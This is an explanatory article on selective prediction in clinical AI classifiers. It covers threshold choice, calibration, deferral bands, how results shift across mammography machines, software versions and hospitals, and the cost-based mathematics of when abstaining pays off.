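# Selective prediction in clinical AI and the choice of decision threshold

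## What a decision threshold does, and what it means for a classifier to abstain

A clinical classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a mammogram, a retinal photograph or a set of blood results, and returns a score for how likely a particular disease is. The usual way to turn that score into a decision is to fix a threshold. A score above it counts as positive and leads to treatment or a further test, and a score below it counts as negative. Selective prediction also lets the classifier abstain. It decides only the cases where its answer looks reliable, and the rest go to a clinician or to another test. Engineers have studied the idea since the 1950s, mostly under the name "reject option", and the spread of machine learning into areas such as medical diagnosis has renewed interest in it.

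### The same patients at different thresholds

In a hypothetical screening programme with 10,000 participants, 200 have the disease, a prevalence of 2%. A classifier gives each person a score between 0 and 1. People with the disease tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap.

| Score | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 10 | 8,820 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20 | 490 |
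| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30 | 294 |
| Above 0.7 | 140 | 196 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

Suppose the programme sets its threshold at 0.5. Of the 200 people with the disease, the classifier labels 170 positive (true positives) and 30 negative (false negatives). Of the 9,800 people without it, the classifier labels 490 positive (false positives) and 9,310 negative (true negatives). Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who are labelled positive, here 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who are labelled negative, here 95%. Together, sensitivity and specificity are the operating point.

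If the programme lowers the threshold to 0.3, with the same patients and classifier, it finds 20 more people with the disease and raises 490 more false alarms, about 25 for each extra case. Raising the threshold to 0.7 has the opposite effect.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive calls | Positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 90% | 1,170 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 95% | 660 | 26% |
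| 0.7 | 70% | 98% | 336 | 42% |

*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for diagnostic tests in general. A highly sensitive test misses few cases, so its negative results are useful for ruling a disease out. A highly specific test raises few false alarms, so its positive results are useful for ruling a disease in. With AI, "rule-out" and "rule-in" have a stronger meaning, which is that no clinician checks the classifier's negative or positive call.

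Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.0. Drawing straight lines through the three operating points above gives an AUC of about 0.95. The AUC describes how well the scores rank people, but it does not show which threshold a hospital uses, and a hospital has to work at one point on the curve.

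A classifier's threshold dependence is how much its results change when the threshold shifts slightly. A shift in the scores has the same effect as a shift in the threshold. If a new scanner adds 0.05 to everybody's score, the results change just as if the programme had lowered its threshold by 0.05.

### Predictive values and prevalence

A woman with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that she has the disease, which sensitivity does not tell her. The positive predictive value does: it is the share of positive calls that are right. The negative predictive value is the matching share of negative calls. Both depend on prevalence:

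positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a threshold of 0.5, the screening programme has a positive predictive value of 26% and a negative predictive value of 99.7%. In a specialist clinic where 2,500 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same classifier, with sensitivity still at 85% and specificity at 95%, would produce 2,125 true positives and 375 false positives. The positive predictive value would therefore rise to 85%, while the negative predictive value would fall to 95%.

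Habibzadeh gives the example of the prostate specific antigen (PSA) blood test, using a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93% at the usual cut-off. He assumes that an 80-year-old man has about an 80% chance of prostate cancer before the test, so a positive result means a 97% chance of cancer. For a 25-year-old with a prior chance of 0.5%, the same result means a chance of less than 5%.

Sensitivity and specificity stay constant in this arithmetic when prevalence changes, because sensitivity describes only the ill and specificity only the healthy. In practice they can change, because disease varies in severity and a clinic with more ill people often has more severely ill people too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes the usual pattern, in which a test developed among patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease typically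 has lower sensitivity and higher specificity as a screening tool in primary care. An umbrella review of 23 meta-analyses that Habibzadeh cites found only part of that pattern, with specificity lower where prevalence was higher and sensitivity almost unchanged. A hospital therefore cannot assume that it will get the operating point that a developer measured elsewhere.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

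Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between these predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the working definition that if a model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients, about one in ten of them should have the condition or go on to develop it.

The invented classifier is well calibrated in the specialist clinic. If scores are distributed the same way in the clinic and the screening programme among people with the disease, and also among people without it, then 40% of clinic patients scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 have the disease, as do 63% of those between 0.5 and 0.7 and 92% of those above 0.7. In the screening programme the corresponding figures are 4%, 9% and 42%. The classifier ranks people equally well in both settings, but the probabilities it gives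 in the screening programme are far too high. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one in the clinic. The odds there before the test were one to three, so the score multiplies the odds of disease by 27. In the screening programme the odds before the test are 2 to 98, and multiplying them by 27 gives about 0.55 to one, a chance of 36%.

Prevalence is only one cause of poor calibration, and a change in prevalence does not always shift a model's errors in the expected direction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, where 44% of 4,888 patients had it, the model overestimated risk, although the higher prevalence would be expected to make it underestimate. Its estimates were also too extreme, a common result of overfitting, where a model has learned the random noise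 in its development data. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome.

Poor calibration matters most when the threshold is itself a probability. British doctors, for example, have used a 20% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years as the threshold for offering preventive treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models on data from 2 million British patients. The AUCs were almost equal, but NICE Framingham's was slightly higher (0.776, against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011), so choosing by AUC would have favored it. However, NICE Framingham overestimated risk, which would lead to overtreatment. At the 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

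*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) sorts 32 performance measures into five domains and recommends that evaluators focus on discrimination (how well the scores separate the ill from the healthy), calibration and clinical utility. But machine learning studies across medicine still leave out calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

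### Abstention and deferral

A classifier abstains when it gives no decision on a case. Deferral is abstention followed by a decision from a named human or a further test. The distinction is easy to overlook in the technical literature, where a case is often left out of the calculation once the classifier abstains. In the clinic, somebody still has to decide whether to treat the patient.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which a selective classifier has two functions. One produces an answer, and the other produces an uncertainty score meant to rank cases by how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the score is at or below a threshold, the classifier gives its answer. Otherwise it abstains, outputting a special symbol for "no decision". Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides, and the deferral rate is the remaining share.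 Selective risk is the error rate among the decided cases.

The simplest uncertainty score comes from the classifier's own output. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the probability of the most likely class and rejects a case when that probability is below a cut-off. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.7, this rejects every patient whose predicted probability of the positive class is between 0.3 and 0.7. A range like this, between a lower and an upper threshold, is called a deferral band. A stricter cut-off of 0.9 would widen the band to 0.1–0.9, leaving fewer errors among the decided cases but sending more patients to the clinic.

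If the classifier in the screening programme abstains on scores from 0.3 to 0.7, it defers 834 people, 50 of whom have the disease. It decides the other 9,166, a coverage of 92%. It misses the 10 ill people who scored below 0.3 and raises false alarms for the 196 healthy people who scored above 0.7, so it makes 206 errors and its selective risk is 2.2%. With a single threshold at 0.5 it made 520 errors, an error rate of 5.2%, so deferral appears to more than halve the error rate.

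Whether deferral makes the programme more accurate depends on how many errors the clinicians make on the 834 deferred cases. The classifier alone would have made 314 errors on them, for a total of 520 across the programme. If the clinicians make 150, the total falls to 356. If they also make 314, it stays at 520, and if they make 400, it rises to 606. Selective risk is 2.2% in all three scenarios because it does not include the clinicians' decisions. System performance, the accuracy of classifier and clinicians together over all 10,000 people, does change. High human error rates on the deferred cases are plausible, since an image that is ambiguous to a classifier may well be ambiguous to a radiologist.

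Even the total number of errors can mislead, because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad. Suppose the clinicians make the same 314 errors, but miss 30 of the 50 ill people where the classifier would have missed 20. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the programme now finds 160 of the 200 cases instead of 170, so its sensitivity falls from 85% to 80%. A programme that declared all 10,000 people healthy would make only 200 errors, and so would have a lower error rate than every arrangement described so far. Habibzadeh describes one remedy, which is to weight each false negative by how serious it is relative to a false positive.

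Calibration also affects which patients a classifier defers. Scores from 0.3 to 0.7 correspond to a chance of disease not far from even in the specialist clinic, but to a chance of 4% to 9% in the screening programme. A hospital that copied this band from one setting to the other would therefore defer a different kind of patient. Rabanser notes more generally that poorly calibrated scores can undermine a carefully chosen cut-off. However, the common recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the scores without changing their order, so if a wrong answer ranks as more certain than a right one, it will still do so after recalibration.

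### Three reasons for abstaining

A classifier may abstain because a case is borderline. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "ambiguity rejection" for abstention in regions where the classifier cannot recover the true relation between the data and the disease. This can happen because ill and healthy patients look alike in the data the classifier receives, or because the model is too simple for the pattern. More training examples of the same sort will not solve either problem. When patients look alike, telling them apart requires a different kind of information, which is a reason to defer to another test and not only to a second reader of the same image.

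A classifier may also abstain because a case is unlike its training data, which Hendrickx and colleagues call "novelty rejection". For example, a classifier trained on adults may be given a child's case, or a case of a disease that was absent from its training set. When the patients as a whole differ from those in the training data, the difference is called distribution shift. A deferral band is a poor defence against unfamiliar cases, because they can easily receive a score of 0.99. Rabanser notes that the output-based score is overconfident on unrecognisable inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that instead compares each new case with the training data before the classifier processes it. This filter has no information about the classifier's mistakes, so it does little for borderline cases.

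Finally, the input may be unusable, as with a blurred photograph, a loose electrode or a clotted blood sample. Machine learning researchers tend to treat these as a form of novelty, and Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors among the causes of outliers. The difference matters in a clinic because the obvious response to an unusable input is to repeat the measurement, while repeating a good photograph of a borderline eye achieves little. Diagnostic researchers faced this problem long before AI. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* proposes expanding the usual table of four outcomes to six, so that results that are neither positive nor negative are still counted, and redefines sensitivity and specificity to match.

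A prediction for a single patient can be uncertain because the score is near 0.5, which signals low confidence, or because the score is unstable. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) make this distinction in *Second opinion needed*. They trained a heart disease model 1,000 times on resampled data and looked at two patients with average predicted risks of 55% and 65%. The predictions had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. The scores alone don't show this difference, and they would seek more information about the patient with the wider spread before making a decision.

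### The middle zone before AI

Doctors used a middle zone between treating and not treating long before they had classifiers. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) defined this zone mathematically by deriving two probabilities of disease, a "testing" threshold and a higher "test-treatment" threshold. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without further tests. The test is worth doing only between the two. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment, so a safer test widens the range of probabilities in which testing makes sense.

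In 1990 the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein argued for dividing test results into three zones. *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (Coste and Pouchot, 2003) offered a way to calculate the boundaries, to avoid forcing a "black or white" decision on results that do not support one. A wide grey zone, like a wide deferral band, leaves many patients without an answer.

Machine abstention came from work on the automatic reading of printed text. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) designed a system to read characters corrupted by wear and noise. It had one output channel for each character and an additional "rejection channel". One of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between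 the probabilities of error and rejection. Much of the later work on selective prediction starts from these two papers. However, a rejected character took only a little of a clerk's time, and Chow did not need to consider whether the clerk could read it.

### Two claims for deferral

One argument for deferral in medicine is that it makes results depend less on the exact threshold. Whether it does depends on how many patients have scores near the edges of the deferral band and how well clinicians handle the patients who cross those edges. With a single threshold at 0.5, a small shift in the scores moves some patients directly from negative to positive. If the classifier instead defers on scores from 0.3 to 0.7, the same shift leaves those patients in the clinician's queue, but it moves others into or out of the queue at 0.3 and 0.7.

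The other claim is that abstention benefits patients. Kompa and colleagues call the capacity to express uncertainty "a necessary capability to enable safe clinical deployment". They argue partly by analogy with physicians, who seek a second opinion on an unusual case, and they expect abstention to bring in more expertise or data when a model is unsure. For patients to be better off, the classifier has to abstain on the cases it would have got wrong, the clinician has to do better on those cases than the classifier would have, and the better decisions have to lead to better care. A low selective risk is evidence only about the cases the classifier kept.

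## How much results at a fixed threshold vary between hospitals, machines and software versions

A developer usually chooses a classifier's threshold on data from its own test sites, and hospitals elsewhere then apply it to different patients, machines and software. The most detailed evidence of how this affects results comes from breast screening. Screening programmes keep their mammograms and learn over the following years which women had cancer, so researchers can run a classifier on old images and calculate its recall rate, the share of women it would have recalled for further tests.

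### One threshold on different X-ray machines

In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran a commercial classifier called Mia on 55,916 screening mammograms from 2016 to 2019. All came from one model of X-ray machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, on which nobody had yet evaluated Mia. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the developer's threshold of 0.1117 (on a scale from 0 to 1) it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled.

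The developer then used a sample of 16,204 local screens to set a new threshold, which revealed that Mia's recall rate on four of the five machines had jumped on the date of an upgrade to the machine's own software, from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates were between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's specificity barely changed, from 95.1% to 95.6%. With a separate threshold for each software version (0.2712 and 0.4319), Mia's recall rate on the remaining mammograms fell to 13.0%, with a sensitivity of 91.4%. The first reader recalled 5.4% of the same women, with a sensitivity of 86.1%.

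A machine's software processes the X-ray image before anyone sees it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) points out that classifiers learn from these processed images and may do worse on images processed differently. Such differences are common. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists at least nine Hologic software versions in one dataset of about 40,000 studies, including both versions from the Scottish upgrade.

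*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared three makes of machine within one Swiss screening programme. The study ran ProFound AI, a commercial classifier with scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023. A shared threshold of 23 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the machines. The study also calculated a threshold for each machine separately in the same way.

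| Machine | Threshold | Mammograms flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23 (shared) | 23.5% | 90.5% | 76.9% |
| Siemens | 37 (own) | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 23 (shared) | 22.7% | 90.5% | 77.6% |
| GE | 30 (own) | 17.2% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 23 (shared) | 5.0% | 65.7% | 95.4% |
| Philips | 16 (own) | 8.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |

Philips images scored lower whether or not the woman had cancer. The median score was 3 on Philips, 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE. Among cancers that screening had detected, the medians were 28, 75 and 74, respectively. The gap remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and family history. With separate thresholds, the classifier flagged a third fewer mammograms overall and found two more cancers.

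Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machine stayed poor even with its own threshold, and that programmes may have to stop using a classifier on some machines. The evidence for this is thin, because only 35 women with cancer had Philips mammograms. The classifier found 27 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%. The comparison with radiologists is more worrying, because they had found 33 of the 35, whereas on Siemens images the classifier found slightly more of the cancers than they had. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which makes the results with separate thresholds look somewhat better than they would on new patients.

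A Google classifier had a similar problem in a live setting. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set its threshold on images from around 2016, then ran it at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24 without influencing any woman's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the classifier's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for first readers at both services. The target was a rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and only the first service met it.

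A higher rate of cancer among the women screened cannot explain recall rates this high. Screening detected cancer in 0.79% of the women, so even doubling that figure would add less than one percentage point to the recall rate. Most of the extra recalls must have been of women without cancer whose scores had risen. Kelly and colleagues suspect newer X-ray machines, among other causes. In their older images, the classifier recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the X-ray model used in the Scottish study, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

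### A new version of the classifier

Hospitals also update the classifier itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, another commercial product, on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms, all from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. A threshold of 10 stayed about as strict after the update, with 10.1% of examinations reaching it under the old version and 10.7% under the new one. The new version also ranked women better. Among cancers that screening had detected, the share scoring 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, and the AUC for these cancers rose from 0.949 to 0.976.

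The old version gave a score of 10 to 90 of 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and the new version gave that score to 89. But 24 of the women dropped below 10 and 23 others rose to it, so results for individual women were less stable than the totals.

### The same product in different hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model had static coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so every hospital used the same formula. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

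The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, adapts to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, the study found the score, from 0 to 100, at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

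| Health system | Score for 60% sensitivity | AUC | Specificity | Visits with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but local training had not put the scores on a common scale. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would detect fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. How well the scores ranked patients also differed between sites, which Wong and colleagues connect with differences in the patients. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two systems made up only of specialist referral centres, whose patients stay longer and become septic later. Predictive values also depend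 on prevalence. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity, but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The 60% is a share of the sepsis cases left after exclusions, and the proportion excluded varied by site. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

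Photograph quality also matters in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven systems on retinal photographs from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta (*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*). Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% between systems, and specificity from 60% to 84%. Negative predictive values were 91% to 98% in Atlanta but 78% to 91% in Seattle.

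Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to prevalence, which they give as 15% in Atlanta and 30% in Seattle, but those figures count every ungradable photograph as a case. Without the ungradable photographs, 12% of visits in Atlanta and 14% in Seattle showed retinopathy. The sites differed more in the share of photographs that were ungradable, which was 16% in Seattle, where staff did not routinely dilate patients' pupils, and 2% in Atlanta, where they did. Better photographs might therefore help Seattle more than a new threshold would.

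Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, held the hospital constant and ran eight systems on the same 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Sensitivity for retinopathy that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the false positive rate from 13.5% to 69.5%. Part of this spread comes from the vendors' choice of threshold. Six of the eight systems had a second approved threshold that gave fewer false positives but lower sensitivity. Thresholds do not explain all of the spread, because EyeArt had both a higher sensitivity than Eyecheckup AI (98.2% against 95.8%) and a lower false positive rate (39.8% against 60.1%).

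Results also varied with patients' age. Among patients with no referable retinopathy, one system, DRISTi, wrongly flagged 25% of visits by those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of visits by those aged 75 and over. A clinic with older patients would get a much lower specificity from the same software and threshold.

### Telling a score shift from a loss of ranking

These studies mix several kinds of change, and only one of them is purely a threshold problem. In the hypothetical screening programme with 10,000 participants and a threshold of 0.5, a new scanner might add 0.2 to every score, up to the maximum of 1. Alternatively, prevalence might double. Or the scanner might blur some tumours, so that 30 of the 140 ill people who used to score above 0.7 now score below 0.3.

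| Change | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive calls | Effect of a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 95% | 660 | |
| Every score rises by 0.2 | 95% | 90% | 1,170 | 0.7 restores the old results |
| Prevalence doubles to 4% | 85% | 95% | 820 | None needed to restore sensitivity or specificity |
| 30 ill people drop below 0.3 | 70% | 95% | 630 | 0.3 gives only 80% sensitivity, at 90% specificity |

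The blurred tumours are the most dangerous change and the hardest to notice. The programme misses 30 more people with the disease, but positive calls fall by less than 5%. Kelly and colleagues monitored the recall rate because cancer outcomes were not yet available. Monitoring the recall rate can detect a large shift in scores, but it would probably not detect a loss of this kind.

The AUC helps distinguish a shift in scores from worse ranking, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged. The London results, with a stable AUC and a doubled recall rate, look like a score shift. A lower AUC can result from the mix of patients rather than a fault in the machine or its software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that Transpara's AUC fell from 0.955 among women with the least dense breasts to 0.857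 among those with the densest. A clinic with many such women would have a lower AUC even if its equipment worked properly. The AUC also averages over all thresholds, so it can stay the same while sensitivity changes at the one threshold a hospital uses.

How well a study separates these causes depends on what it holds constant. Larsen and colleagues changed only the classifier, so the patients cannot explain their result. The Scottish upgrade is nearly as informative, because the same machines served the same region before and after, and the jumps came at different times on different machines. Comparisons between hospitals are the weakest, because patients, equipment, and clinical habits all differ. In addition, nobody can calculate an AUC or try another threshold for the seven systems Lee and colleagues studied, because those systems returned only "refer" or "do not refer", without scores.

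### Resetting the threshold or realigning the scores

If the scores have only shifted, a hospital can fix the problem by resetting the threshold, without deferral. The most direct method uses local patients whose diagnosis is known, but in screening this takes a lot of data. The Scottish calibration sample included 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the developer needed 35 more from after the software upgrade to set a stable threshold. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in any subgroup takes about 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, and their eight weeks in London produced 73. A hospital has to start collecting cases again for each new machine or software version.

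Resetting the threshold by recall rate is faster because it needs no diagnoses. In London this took about two weeks of data, but the recall rate varied considerably from week to week, which makes a real shift harder to tell from chance.

Another option is to keep the threshold and correct the scores. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, which Roschewitz and colleagues introduced in 2023 to recover the intended balance of sensitivity and specificity after a change in how images are acquired. The method replaces each score from the new site with the score at the same percentile of a reference distribution. In the Swiss data, a Philips mammogram with the median score of 3 would get the Siemens median of 10, and one at the upper quartile, 6, would get 21. The Siemens threshold of 37 would then flag about 13% of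 Philips mammograms, compared with 5% at the shared threshold. Radiologists would also see scores that mean roughly the same thing on every machine, which separate thresholds do not achieve.

The method needs no diagnoses, but it assumes that the two sites have a similar mix of patients. This assumption looks reasonable for the Siemens and Philips groups, where about 6 in 1,000 women had cancer. It would not hold between the hypothetical screening programme and a specialist clinic where 2,500 of 10,000 patients are ill. If the clinic's scores were aligned to the screening programme's, the classifier would call only 660 clinic patients positive, so its sensitivity could not exceed 26%. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* lists the same technique as a way to detect changes in prevalence. A hospital whose scores rise therefore has to know whether its machines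 or its patients have changed before it realigns the scores.

### What remains for deferral

Neither remedy changes the order in which the classifier ranks a hospital's patients on a given machine. If the classifier can't detect tumours in a machine's images, somebody has to notice and send those images to a human reader. Whether an uncertainty score can do this on unfamiliar equipment is a separate empirical question. A hospital also needs some weeks of new scores before it can realign them. Even with a corrected threshold, the classifier may not be good enough to decide alone. After recalibration, Mia's recall rate was 13.0%, well above the 9% that UK screening standards allow.

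Deferral could help with all of these, but a score shift also changes which patients a deferral band sends to clinicians. Suppose the Swiss programme let ProFound AI rule out cancer on every mammogram with a score of 3 or less and sent the rest to radiologists. The classifier would rule out cancer on at most a quarter of the mammograms from Siemens machines, but on 53% of those from the Philips machine. Radiologists would therefore read the smallest share of mammograms from the machine on which the classifier had missed the most cancers.

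## The mathematics of deferral and when it reduces dependence on the threshold

In theory, the two edges of a deferral band follow from the losses assigned to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral.

### From costs to a deferral band

In the simplest case, a false positive and a false negative each carry a loss of 1, and a deferral carries a loss of c. If a patient's chance of disease is p, a negative call has an expected loss of p, because it is wrong that often, and a positive call has an expected loss of 1 − p. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore to call the patient negative when p is below c, call the patient positive when p is above 1 − c, and defer in between. This is Chow's rule, after his 1970 paper. Applying it doesn't require knowing p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where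 it is enough to know that p is above 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, deferral is never worthwhile, because the better of the two calls is wrong at most half the time.

In medicine a missed disease usually costs more than a false alarm. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, sets out the rule for unequal costs. If a false negative costs c_FN, a false positive costs c_FP and a deferral costs c_d, a negative call costs p × c_FN on average and a positive call costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Comparing each with c_d gives:

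call negative if p < c_d ÷ c_FN

call positive if p > 1 − c_d ÷ c_FP

defer in between

Suppose a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so c_FN is 10 and c_FP is 1, and a deferral has a penalty of 0.2. The classifier defers every patient whose chance of disease is between 0.02 and 0.80. A classifier that cannot defer would use the single threshold at which positive and negative calls have the same expected penalty, c_FP ÷ (c_FN + c_FP), which is 1/11 or 0.091. The deferral band shrinks towards that threshold as the penalty for deferral rises.

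| Cost of a deferral | Call negative below | Call positive above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.91 or more | 0.091 | 0.091 |

In the last row the band is empty. An immediate decision has its highest expected cost, 0.909, for a patient with p = 0.091, whichever call the hospital makes. A hospital should therefore never defer if a deferral costs more than 0.909. In general, the band is empty unless c_d is below c_FN × c_FP ÷ (c_FN + c_FP), a condition that Hu credits to an earlier paper by Pietraszek.

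These edges are probabilities, so they match the classifier's scores only where it is well calibrated. The hypothetical classifier is calibrated in the specialist clinic, where a quarter of patients are ill, so the band there runs from a score of 0.02 to a score of 0.80. In the screening programme, where 2% are ill, the same probabilities correspond to scores of 0.25 and 0.985. A patient who scores 0.25 has an average chance of disease, which is 25% in the clinic but 2% in the screening programme, the lower edge of the band. A hospital has to use its own data to estimate which scores correspond to the edges.

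Putting a number on the costs is often difficult. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that errors and deferrals may not have the same units. A hospital can avoid assigning a cost to deferral by fixing the highest selective risk it will accept and maximizing coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimizing selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same form of rule as explicit costs. The classifier ranks patients by the expected cost of its best immediate decision and defers those above a cut-off. To meet the target exactly, it may have to choose at random whether to defer patients who fall right at the cut-off.

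This ranking can differ from a ranking by the chance of error. With the costs above, a patient with a 5% chance of disease gets a negative call with an expected cost of 0.5, and a patient with a 60% chance gets a positive call with an expected cost of 0.4. The classifier should therefore defer the 5% patient first, although that call has a 5% chance of being wrong and the other has a 40% chance. An uncertainty score that measures only the chance of error would defer the 60% patient first.

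Real cost ratios can be much higher than ten to one. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) uses a ratio of 162 for breast screening in the United States. Earlier researchers had inferred this ratio from radiologists' recall decisions, assuming that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance between missed cancers and false alarms. At that ratio, the single threshold is a 0.6% chance of cancer. If the cost of a deferral is still a fifth of that of a false alarm, the classifier could rule out only women whose chance of cancer is below about 0.12%.

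### When the clinician also makes mistakes

Chow's rule gives deferral a fixed penalty, as if the clinician were always right. Missed diagnoses raise the penalty for deferring ill patients, and false alarms raise it for healthy patients. Hu's most general version accounts for these errors by giving each group its own deferral penalty.

Medicine has had its own formulas for an imperfect second opinion since Pauker and Kassirer. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, restate them for tuberculosis. If Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the follow-up test, and the costs are as above, the two edges are:

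lower edge = (1 − Sp) × c_FP ÷ [(1 − Sp) × c_FP + Se × c_FN]

upper edge = Sp × c_FP ÷ [Sp × c_FP + (1 − Se) × c_FN]

If a missed case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, deferring to a clinician with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the lowest expected cost when the predicted probability of disease is between 0.011 and 0.47. This band leaves out the cost of the clinician's time. Adding 0.2 for each reading narrows it to between 0.033 and 0.37. With the same reading cost, the band for a clinician who never errs is 0.02 to 0.80.

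Clinicians' errors shrink the deferral band mostly at its upper edge. For a patient with a 60% chance of disease, an immediate positive call has an expected loss of 0.4. Deferring to a clinician who has a 10% risk of missing the disease has an expected loss of at least 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6, even before counting the clinician's time. A hospital that set the upper edge at 0.80 by assuming perfect readers would defer such patients and make its results worse. If each reading added more than 0.73 to the loss, the band would be empty.

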